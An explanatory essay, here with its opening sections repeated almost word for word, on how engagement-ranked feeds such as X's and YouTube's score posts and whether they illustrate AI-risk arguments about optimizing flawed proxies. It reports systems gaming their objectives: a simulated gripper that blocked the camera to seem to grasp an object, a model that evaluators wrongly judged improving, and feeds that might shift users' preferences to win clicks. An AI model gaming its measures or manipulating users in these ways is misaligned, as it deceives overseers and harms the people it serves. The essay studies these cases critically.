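# Engagement-Optimizing Feeds as a Test Case for Strong Optimization in the Open World

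## How does a feed decide what to show, and what is it told to maximize?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Amazon and Netflix made recommender systems widely known around 2000 by using them to suggest products and films. Today they are most visible in the feeds of social media and video platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and TikTok, where they pick the few dozen items a person sees on opening the app.

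Until 2016 Twitter mostly showed people what the accounts they followed had posted or shared, newest first. A feed that shows posts from followed accounts in that order is a chronological feed, and researchers usually use it as the comparison in experiments. Then the large platforms began to rank posts. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it switched to ranking, its users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched that year, made following almost irrelevant, because a video can reach anyone the software predicts will watch it. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes this history. Most big platforms now use an engagement-ranked feed, which is ordered mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement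 is the user behaviour that platforms measure, predict and reward, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time.

Some writers on AI risk cite engagement-optimizing feeds as proof that powerful optimization of an imperfect objective already does harm outside the laboratory. Others answer that the harm is small or disputed, that platforms can correct it, or that it comes from business aims rather than the software. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what the software computes.

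### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of its code, first in March 2023, when it was still Twitter, and again in a series of releases during 2026. In May, X (2026) published documentation explaining what happens when a user opens the "For You" feed.

The system first looks up which accounts the user follows and which posts they have recently liked, answered or shared. It then gathers candidates from recent posts by followed accounts and from the rest of the platform. The rest of the platform is far too large to examine post by post, so X uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and a second to turn every post into a list of the same length. The system then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This pass can be crude because it only has to find a manageable set of plausible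 posts, which are ranked later.

The system then filters out duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from accounts or contain words the user has muted.

The remaining posts go to the ranking model, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from its language model Grok. For each post, the model estimates the probability of every response that X tracks. The May documentation lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, opening the author's profile and pausing on the post, as well as the negative responses of tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The model learned to make these estimates from records of what users did with earlier posts, so in effect it predicts a user's response from how similar users responded to similar posts.

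A feed's ranking model is largely limited to finding patterns in behaviour. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan points out that their expertise goes into the design of the app rather than the model. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped. Even so, the models are poor at predicting what any one person will engage with. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent. The models are much better at spotting what will appeal to a great many people or to some small group.

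The system then combines the probabilities into a single score for each post and adjusts it. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent. The system may also raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place to test whether people like it. The ranking reduces the initial few thousand candidates to 50. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and gore, and the user gets 35.

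### The score

The ranking turns on one line of arithmetic:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … and so on through every response.

The score is Σ wᵢ × pᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's estimate of how likely this user is to respond to this post in way i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives to that response. Unwelcome responses have negative weights. Facebook adopted a similar weighted sum in 2018.

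The model learns the probabilities from data, while people at the company choose the weights and change them often. Because the weights change so often, Twitter kept them in a separate file in 2023 and had to publish them apart from the code, as Narayanan noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). Engineers used to set far more by hand. Facebook's formula of around 2010, EdgeRank, multiplied a hand-built measure of how close the user was to the poster by a hand-set weight for the type of item (photos above text, for instance), then lowered the score as the item aged. Machine learning has since replaced nearly all of that hand-tuning. The weights on responses are one of the few remaining parts of the system where people at the company must decide what counts as a good result.

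The weights multiply forecasts of how one viewer will respond, not the likes or reports a post has already collected. When X's file showed −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, people wrongly concluded that one report "cancels" 468 likes. JOPR explains that reports are very rare, so their predicted probability is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the ranking at all. Rarity also explains part of the gap between the weights for replies and likes.

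The choice of weights still decides which posts win. Suppose two posts are competing for the top of one user's feed. One is a photograph of a treehouse that a neighbour has just finished. The other is a claim that parents who hand their children a tablet in restaurants are lazy. The weights below are those Twitter published in 2023, as Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed them after an early revision. The probabilities are invented and set high to keep the decimals short.

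| Response | Weight (2023) | Treehouse: probability | Treehouse: points | Tablets: probability | Tablets: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| Score | | | 0.124 | | 0.430 |

The user is four times as likely to like the treehouse post, but the post about tablets scores more than three times as high. Nearly all of its score comes from the 3 per cent chance that the user will reply, quite possibly to object. If a reply had the same weight as a repost, 1.0, and nothing else changed, the order would reverse, with the treehouse post scoring 0.074 and the tablets post 0.055. With these probabilities, the tablets post ranks higher whenever the reply weight is above about 1.7. The model makes the same predictions about the user in both cases, and it has no category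 for "provocative". A high reply weight, which somebody may have chosen to encourage conversation, is enough to favour posts that people argue with.

Twitter changed its published weights almost immediately after releasing them. An early analysis, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, quoted a version in which a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author then answered counted as much as 75.

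X's 2026 releases show a new prediction model inside the old formula. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of how X's ranking spreads false claims, notes that the January release kept the additive score and that the weights X published in August cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Andrew Hutchinson, 2026) gives the rest of the August weights: about 20 for copying a post's link to share it, 5 for a quote or a share by private message, 4 for a new follow, 1 for a repost and still 0.5 for a like. With those weights, the treehouse post scores 0.090 and the tablets post 0.175, so the provocative tablets post still leads, but by less. JOPR found that a reply earns a bonus of 15 on top of the 5 when the post is an original by a mutual follow, so replies between people who follow each other count for more than they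 did in 2023.

My table left out the negative weights, and they can matter a great deal.

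## How does a feed decide what to show, and what is it told to maximize?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Amazon and Netflix made recommender systems widely known around 2000 by using them to suggest products and films. Today these systems are most visible in the feeds of platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and TikTok, where they pick the few dozen items a person sees on opening the app.

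Until 2016, Twitter mostly showed people what the accounts they followed had posted or shared, newest first. This is called a chronological feed, and it is the usual comparison in experiments. Large platforms then began to rank posts. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it made the change, its users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched that year, made following almost irrelevant, because a video can reach anyone who is predicted to watch it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, recounts this history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most big platforms now use an engagement-ranked feed, which is ordered mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is the user behaviour that platforms measure, predict and reward: clicks, likes,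 replies, shares and watch time.

Some writers on AI risk cite these feeds as proof that powerful optimization of an imperfect objective already does harm outside the laboratory. Others reply that the harm is small or disputed, that platforms can correct it, or that it comes from business aims rather than the software. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what the software computes.

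### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of its code, first in March 2023, when it was still Twitter, and again in a series of releases during 2026. In May, X (2026) released documentation describing what happens when a user opens the "For You" feed.

The system first looks up which accounts the user follows and which posts they have recently liked, replied to or shared. It then gathers candidate posts, some from the recent posts of followed accounts and some from the rest of the platform. The rest of the platform is far too large to examine post by post, so X uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and a second to turn every post into a list of the same length. The system then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This pass can be crude because it only has to find a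 manageable set of plausible posts, which the system puts in order later.

The system then filters out duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from accounts or contain words the user has muted.

The remaining posts go to the ranking model, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from the language model Grok. For each post, the model estimates the probability that the user will respond in each of the ways X tracks. The May documentation lists fifteen responses, including liking, replying, reposting, opening the author's profile and pausing on the post. Tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting are the negative responses on the list. The model learned to make these estimates from records of what users did with earlier posts, so each estimate roughly summarizes how similar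 users responded to similar posts.

Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan points out that behavioural expertise goes into the design of the app. The ranking algorithms are largely limited to finding patterns in behaviour, with no theory of human weakness written into them. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of roughly half a million videos watched or skipped. Even so, the algorithms are poor at predicting what any one person will engage with. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent. The algorithms are much better at predicting what will appeal to a great many people or to some small group.

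The system then combines the probabilities into a single score per post and adjusts it. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score and a third 43.75 per cent, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score. One little-seen post by a small account may be moved up to around fifteenth place to give it a chance to find readers. The ranking narrows the few thousand initial candidates to 50. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and gore, and the user gets 35.

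### The score

The ranking turns on one line of arithmetic:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + … and so on through every response.

A post's score is Σ wᵢ × pᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's estimate of the probability that the user will respond to the post in way i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that response. Unwelcome responses have negative weights. Facebook adopted a similar weighted sum in 2018.

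The model learns the probabilities from data, while people at the company choose the weights and change them often. Because of these frequent changes, Twitter kept the weights in a separate file in 2023 and had to publish them apart from the code, as Narayanan noted in a second piece for the institute, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). Engineers used to set far more by hand. Facebook's formula of around 2010, EdgeRank, combined a hand-built measure of how close the user was to the poster with a hand-set weight for the type of item (higher for photos than for text, for instance) and lowered the result as the item aged. Machine learning has since taken over most of that work, but the weights on responses are one of the few parts where people at the company still have to decide what counts as a good result.

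The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will respond to a post in various ways, not the likes or reports the post has already collected. When X's file showed −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, people calculated that one report "cancels" 468 likes. JOPR explains why that is wrong. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the ranking at all. Rarity probably also explains part of the gap between the weights for replies and likes.

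A weight can decide which post ranks higher, whatever the reason for it. Suppose two posts are competing for the top of one user's feed. One is a photograph of a neighbour's newly finished treehouse. The other is a complaint that parents who hand their children a tablet in restaurants are lazy. The weights below are those Twitter published in 2023, as Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed them after an early revision. The probabilities are invented, and set high to keep the decimals short.

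| Response | Weight (2023) | Treehouse: probability | Treehouse: points | Tablets: probability | Tablets: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| Score | | | 0.124 | | 0.430 |

The user is four times as likely to like the treehouse post, but the post about tablets scores more than three times as high. Nearly all of its score comes from the 3 per cent chance that the user will reply, quite possibly to object. If a reply had the same weight as a repost, 1.0, and nothing else changed, the treehouse post would score 0.074 and the tablet post 0.055, reversing their order. With these probabilities, the order changes at a reply weight of about 1.7. The model's forecasts are the same in both cases, and none of them is about whether a post is provocative. A reply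 weight that somebody may have chosen to encourage conversation is enough to favour posts that people argue with.

Twitter's published weights changed almost immediately. An early analysis, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, quoted a version in which a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75.

X's 2026 releases put a new prediction model inside the old formula. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, notes that the January release kept the additive score and that the weights X published in August cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. Andrew Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the other August weights: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a quote or a share by private message, 4 for a new follow, 1 for a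 repost and still 0.5 for a like. With those weights the treehouse scores 0.090 and the tablets 0.175, so the provocative post still leads, but by less. JOPR found that a reply to an original post by a mutual follow earns a bonus of 15 on top of the 5, so such a reply can count for more than it did in 2023.

The table leaves out the negative weights, which can change the ranking. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the code by the user Peter Mick, puts the weight on "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −55.72 by early December 2026. Suppose there is a 2 in 1,000 chance that our user taps "not interested" on the post about tablets, and no chance of it for the treehouse. With the August weight, this lowers the tablet post's score by 0.086 points, putting it just below the treehouse post. Annoyance can therefore lower a post's score if annoyed people tap "not interested", but if they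 reply instead, they raise it.

Mick also found labels, new in November, for posts that try to attract replies. X says its ranking does not count predicted replies to these posts, although Mick could not confirm that this exclusion was switched on. The labels appear to be a fix for behaviour that the reply weight encourages.

In a change that runs the opposite way, the August 2026 code gives a post 0.004 points for each second a user is predicted to pause on it. Twitter's formula ignored pausing in 2023, and Narayanan was glad, because people pause on trashy things they would never choose to share. The new weight is very small, since 125 predicted seconds count as much as one certain like.

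### Clicks, then minutes

Companies that run feeds want advertising revenue and users who come back, and perhaps also users who are glad they came. These goals don't help a computer choose between two posts, since nobody can trace a year's loyalty to a single post. Engagement, such as replies, can be measured within seconds for every post. It therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its makers want.

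Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. This proxy went wrong because a click depends on the thumbnail and title, which viewers see before the video. Uploaders worked on those, and clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualized, became ubiquitous. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, the number of minutes a user would spend on the video. By this measure, a video that the user abandons after a minute counts for only one minute, however tempting the thumbnail.

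The clickbait episode is a small, clear case of specification failure, in which a system does well on its stated objective but misses what its designers intended. The ranking delivered clicks, but YouTube evidently wanted something else, since it changed the target.

Watch time is hard to predict because most recommendations get no click and so no viewing time. Three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, described YouTube's solution in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They started from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the odds of a yes-or-no event, here a click. Ordinarily, every training example counts equally. In YouTube's version, a video the user passed over counted once, while a video the user clicked counted in proportion to the time spent watching it, so a ten-minute view counted ten times as much as a one-minute view.

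A made-up example shows why this works. YouTube offers a certain kind of video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for five minutes each. The unweighted odds of a click are 20 to 980, or about 0.02. Weighting the clicks by minutes watched makes the odds 100 to 980, or 0.102, which is close to the true average watch time of 100 / 1,000, or 0.1 minutes per offer. In general, with N offers, k clicks and watch times Tᵢ, the model learns ΣTᵢ / (N − k), which is close to the average ΣTᵢ / N as long as clicks are rare. YouTube could then sort videos by this estimate of expected watch time, so a thumbnail that doubled the clicks but lost its viewers within seconds no longer helped much.

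Minutes watched are still a proxy, and they count a minute of delight the same as a minute of appalled fascination. Other measures of viewing have flaws too. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, which favors short clips because they are easier to finish. Narayanan suggests this may be why clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate the platform after it lifted its limit on length.

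A platform could keep replacing the measure its feed maximizes, with no obvious point at which to stop. In chess, a fixed rule determines who has won, so a program that maximizes wins is maximizing the right thing. A good feed is an open-world objective, meaning a goal whose success depends on people and society, so that no exact rule or score defines it. Whether an evening on YouTube was well spent depends on what the viewer thinks of it the next morning, and to some extent on how it affects other people.

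A platform could also ask users what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Economists call what people say they want their stated preferences, and what their behaviour suggests they want their revealed preferences. In 2016, YouTube collected thumbs-up ratings and ran surveys, but its engineers trained the model on completed views because they had orders of magnitude more of them. Some platforms do include surveyed value, meaning users' own ratings of whether content was worthwhile, in their rankings, but they usually give it less weight than engagement.

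What people say they want often differs from what their behavior suggests they want. Alissa Cooper and Zander Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compare the feed to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been trying to eat less. The comparison is fair, but it trusts stated preferences a little too much. People also answer surveys with what they would like to be true of themselves, and a guest who says he wants salad may be quite happy with the chips.

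### Which changes survive

A new weight, model or source of candidates usually has to pass an A/B test, in which the platform gives the new version to a random sample of users and leaves a control group on the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the change. The company keeps the change if the metrics it cares about go up.

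TikTok's *X-Rec* (unrelated to the platform X) is a recent example. It finds candidates within particular subject areas in a new way, and the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes two launches. The first raised engagement with the targeted content by 2.4 per cent and had no detectable effect on general engagement. The second raised engagement with the targeted content by another 1.8 per cent and general engagement by 0.0111 per cent, or about one extra interaction for every nine thousand. Telling an effect that small from noise requires a test with an enormous number of users, which TikTok has.

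Engagement therefore enters twice, first in the score that orders the posts and then in the test that decides which scoring rule the company keeps. The test may use broader measures than the score. Cooper and Arnao give TikTok's two key metrics as time spent on the app and continued use over time. A team can propose a weight for any reason, including a principled one, but the company is unlikely to keep it if people then open the app less often.

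According to Narayanan, an ordinary A/B test will detect the problem if a feed leaves people feeling bad after a couple of hours and they stay away the next day. It will probably miss people slowly concluding over six months that the app does nothing for them, because the platform makes countless changes in that time and few tests run that long. Facebook did run a year-long test on notifications. Sending more of them raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over the year, so a test of ordinary length would have picked the wrong version.

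Harm to society is even harder to detect, because the method assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other. Suppose a new ranking spreads false claims about an election. The control group gets the same government as everyone else, so both groups are equally worse off and the test shows no difference between them.

Academic researchers run randomized comparisons of feeds too, but the outcomes they care about, such as mood or warmth towards a political party, have no natural unit. They therefore report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the outcome normally varies among people. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2, raising the average by 0.2 points is an effect of 0.1 SD. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 54 per cent of it,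 and an effect of 0.5 SD would move them above about 69 per cent.

These figures cannot be compared directly with a platform's percentages. If people spend an average of 60 minutes a day on an app, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, a 1 per cent rise in time spent is an effect of only 0.01 SD.

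## Why is the feed cited in arguments about AI risk?

Effects of hundredths of a standard deviation are far smaller than the catastrophes that writers on AI risk have in mind. These writers cite feeds because their argument has a gap in the middle, and feeds are among the few widely used systems that might help fill it.

The classic argument, best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine could in principle devote itself to making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals, if a system pursues them effectively enough, give it reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If both are true, a powerful optimizer with a flawed goal could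 do great harm, but the two theses alone don't show that it probably would.

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this objection in a podcast interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Garfinkel accepts both theses but objects to an inference that often follows them, that people will probably build a dangerous design because most possible designs would be dangerous. He compares this to an airliner with 100 windows that can each be open or shut. All but one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements have at least one window open, yet passengers don't expect to fly with an open window, because engineers don't pick arrangements at random. Likewise, the chance of a dangerous AI system depends on how companies build these systems and whether they tend to catch bad goals before those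 goals do much damage.

The successes in chess, Go and protein structure can't settle what strong optimization does in the open world, because their designers hardly needed a proxy. Chess and Go have exact rules for winning, and researchers can score a predicted protein against the structure they measure in the laboratory. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, contrasts these problems with self-driving, where nobody can write down exactly what makes a passenger comfortable, or when a car should break the law by crossing a double line. A deployed system with an open-world objective is more informative because its designers have to settle for a proxy, and outsiders can watch what the proxy does to people and whether anyone corrects it. Feeds have run on proxies for more than a decade, with billions of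 users.

### The feed as a warning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that maximizes the probability of a click learns to change users instead of learning what they like and showing them that. His reason is that people with more predictable tastes are easier to supply with things to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm can get more clicks by making people more extreme. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post, quotes the passage.

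Russell is describing a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. Causing such a shift might get the system more clicks over time. In an invented example, a user with mixed tastes clicks on 3 of every 100 posts, while a committed partisan clicks on 6 of every 100 partisan posts. If the system fills the first user's feed with partisan posts, it gets only 2 clicks per 100 at first. But if a month of this turns the user into a partisan, the system loses one click per 100 posts for that month and then gains three per 100 for as long as the change lasts.

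Training would favor this trade only if the system gets credit for later clicks. A myopic ranker gets credit only for the user's immediate response, so its training would not favor accepting the month of losses, though it might still change people by accident. Russell's description of the objective was also out of date by 2019, since YouTube had dropped clicks as its target in 2012. That is a smaller problem, because the same logic would apply to replies or watch time.

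According to the blog post, a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell says, but feeds probably don't yet. Making a person more predictable is hard, and a system probably gains far more by showing people what they already like. (Russell later joined a Berkeley team studying recommenders that shift preferences. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, has described the team's work.) Russell's passage describes a mechanism and lists disasters, but it includes no measurements that connect them.

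Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made a broader case that doesn't depend on Russell's mechanism in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good. They treated feeds as a problem of alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want. They argued that platforms optimize clicks and time spent, which are only weakly correlated with what users care about. They thought a better feed would serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to think.

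Their estimate of the damage starts with the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and similar platforms, which they put at about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year. If an aligned recommender would make that time 1 per cent better, the world is losing the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. The 1 per cent is a guess, which they called conservative, and they said the total could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. The top of that range equals all the time people spent on the platforms, so the harm would have to extend well into the rest of their lives to reach it.

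Vendrov and Nixon cared most about feeds as practice for working on far more capable AI. Both kinds of work require engineers to learn what people want from imperfect feedback and to withstand attempts at manipulation. With a feed, engineers can try an idea on millions of people and see the result quickly.

The essay's weak point was its evidence that recommenders damage relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalize people politically. It linked to four sources, which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed in a comment. Two were news articles, which he disregarded. One was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The last reported that phones reduce cognitive capacity, which Shah said could just as easily be due to email. He was not convinced that there was a major problem, nor that there wasn't one. Vendrov agreed that the evidence was weak and speculative,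 and a note saying so was added to the essay in 2021. The argument about practice still holds without this evidence, but those sources don't justify citing feeds as proof of harm.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, states the worry in its most general form in *What failure looks like* (2019), which doesn't mention feeds. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep whatever works, or build a model of Bob and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows which attempts helped. Machine learning makes persuading Bob much easier but does less for helping him judge her. Christiano expects the same gap to widen wherever an easily measured goal stands in for a harder one, such as reported crime for actual crime, or reported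 life satisfaction for a good life.

Christiano thinks people will cope for a while. They will notice that a proxy has gone wrong, choose a better one and ban the worst abuses. The history of feeds so far looks much like this stage. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, and X added labels for posts that fish for replies. Christiano expects repairs to get harder as the systems become too complex for people to understand. People will then need machines to help with the repairs, and will have to give those machines a measurable goal too. He doubts that everyone will ever agree that things have gone wrong, since people will be getting richer and there will be respectable arguments that all is well.

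That makes the scenario hard to test, because it is consistent with a decade of either successful or failed repairs. But feeds can show whether the repairs are getting harder.

### Why small failures might come first

Garfinkel expects developers to catch most bad goals in time. Garfinkel says that in practice a system's goals and abilities take shape together, whereas in the classic picture engineers make a machine more and more intelligent while somebody else tries to work out, before a deadline, what goal to give it. For example, a house-cleaning robot trained in simulation and rewarded for removing dust would soon rip open sofa cushions to get at the dust inside, and its makers would see that they had asked for the wrong thing. In a written follow-up, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel guessed that they would notice before the robot could work a door knob. Nobody would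 buy the robot until its makers found a better way to convey what a clean house is, so they would need some progress on alignment just to have a product.

He also expects progress to be gradual, with companies deploying many moderately capable systems before they have one that could threaten the world. Serious faults should show up first in mild forms. His example is a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to handle the object. People noticed the trick, which was harmless.

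These arguments lowered Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk. He told Lempel and colleagues that his probability of an existential accident, one that destroys humanity or its prospects, had fallen roughly tenfold. In the follow-up he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1 to 1 per cent, which he still thought high enough to justify a lot of work.

Garfinkel also described a case where the reasoning might fail. A crude AI system for planning cities would produce nonsense, and nobody would use it. A somewhat better one might produce plans that look much like a human planner's, but with faults so subtle, and consequences so slow and spread out, that nobody notices them. Garfinkel calls this region an "unhappy valley", where the system is good enough to deploy but its goals are still wrong in ways that are hard to see.

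Developments since 2020 partly support each side. Dragan recalls worrying in 2015 that a robot told to tidy a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards because it wouldn't know that anyone valued the house. Language models now capture this kind of knowledge well. She now worries that nobody has a reliable way to turn a model's knowledge of people's wishes into the target that training optimizes. She describes a study in which researchers trained a model on human feedback, using a task where they also knew the true score. In this small-scale example of the unhappy valley, the human evaluators thought the model was improving while its actual performance got worse.

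### Is the feed in the valley?

Garfinkel didn't take up this question. When a reader asked about a scaled-up version of Facebook's feed, he conceded that it might cause addiction or polarization but thought extinction very unlikely, and the discussion moved on. The valley is still his most useful idea to apply to feeds, because it shows what to look for.

Feeds are plainly good enough to deploy, but some of their faults are harder to see than others. Clickbait was easy to spot, and YouTube acted on it. Users' slow disenchantment and damage to society are much harder to see, since ordinary A/B tests tend to miss both. If feeds do cause these harms, they are a good example of a system that works well enough to deploy but has faults that are hard to see.

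A company's test results look the same whether its feed does hidden harm or none. The platforms' lack of alarm is therefore weak evidence either way, and so is a plausible story about invisible damage. Finding out requires measuring outcomes that the platforms don't optimize.

A reader raised a further difficulty in the discussion of Garfinkel's interview. Garfinkel's robot-makers fix the robot because they lose money if they don't, but the reader argued that a company with a recommender often makes more money by overriding what users would prefer. Someone whose robot destroys the sofa will send the robot back, whereas someone who spends an hour longer on an app than they meant to sees more advertising. So a company might see the fault clearly and still not fix it. The incentive varies with the business. An engineer on Netflix's recommender, replying to Vendrov and Nixon, pointed out that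 Netflix earns its money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, and so ought to want whatever people are willing to pay for.

Even a feed deep in the valley would be evidence for only part of the argument. It would mean that companies can run a flawed optimizer on billions of people for years without fixing it, which is unlikely on Garfinkel's account. It would still be unclear how bad such a flaw could get in a far more capable system.

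### Four claims to test

To carry anyone from "could" to "would", the feed has to satisfy four claims, and people who accept one often reject another.

One reason people cite the feed is that they consider its optimizer strong. Strong optimization is search that pushes an objective far beyond what ordinary or unaided choices would reach. Vendrov and Nixon called the effort behind engagement metrics one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world, but they were counting thousands of engineers as well as the software. Vendrov later said that recommenders that learn by trial and error can carry out complex new sequences of actions. Shah thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. If feeds are weak optimizers, the harm they do is weak evidence about powerful ones, and finding feeds harmless would not be very reassuring.

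The argument also requires engagement to be the wrong objective, not just a proxy, since every workable objective for a feed is a proxy. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the error is systematic because quick, impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered ones, so a system trained on behaviour will favour whatever provokes them. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, trained recommenders on a toy society and found that those maximizing engagement generally left it worse off than aligned ones did, "but not always". A theorem gives conditions under which leaving something valuable out of an objective must end badly, but it's debatable whether feeds meet them.

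People also disagree about what the right objective would be. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) defines the problem as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, designers and society as a whole, which often differ. The Netflix engineer said they didn't know what an "aligned" recommender was or how to measure one, but that people would surely prefer the existing recommendations to random ones. Another reader wasn't so sure, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time. That reader proposed asking, as a very low bar, whether users are better off with the recommender than without it.

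The argument also requires that the harm be real and that the ranking cause it. Shah's question about email applies to much of what people say about social media. Angry posts might do as much damage in chronological order, and unhappy people may simply use feeds more. The best evidence comes from randomized experiments that vary the ranking.

Finally, correction has to be hard, and the people who cite the feed disagree about whether it is. Vendrov and Nixon thought aligned recommenders were inevitable once somebody showed that they were practical and profitable, and guessed that a hundred more people working on the problem could solve a large part of it within a few years. Christiano expects repairs to work for a while and then stop working. If platforms can fix their feeds whenever they seriously try, then feeds are an example of Garfinkel's small failures, which people notice and fix. If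 platforms try and fail, the pessimists have a much better case. If platforms could fix their feeds but prefer not to, the problem is what the companies want, and a better way of specifying goals wouldn't solve it.

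## What happens when the objective leaves out part of what users value?

Suppose a feed has room for 10 units of posts, and its users value two kinds. Compelling posts take up x units and worthwhile posts take up y, so x + y = 10. The platform can measure only the compelling posts, so its proxy is x. At the start, x is 2 and y is 8.

When the platform raises x, the effect on users depends on how much they value each mixture. The table shows this effect for two formulas for that value, ln x + ln y (where ln is the natural logarithm) and √x + √y. Both have diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit of one kind is worth less than the last.

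| Compelling (x) | Worthwhile (y) | ln x + ln y | √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 0 | no lower limit | 3.16 |

With either formula, the platform's first changes help users, because their feeds had too little compelling content. A survey taken at (5, 5) would find them happier than before, and a company that saw engagement and satisfaction rising together would have good reason to continue. By (8, 2), the proxy has quadrupled, but users are only as well off as they were at the start. Further changes in the same direction leave them worse off than if the platform had never changed the feed.

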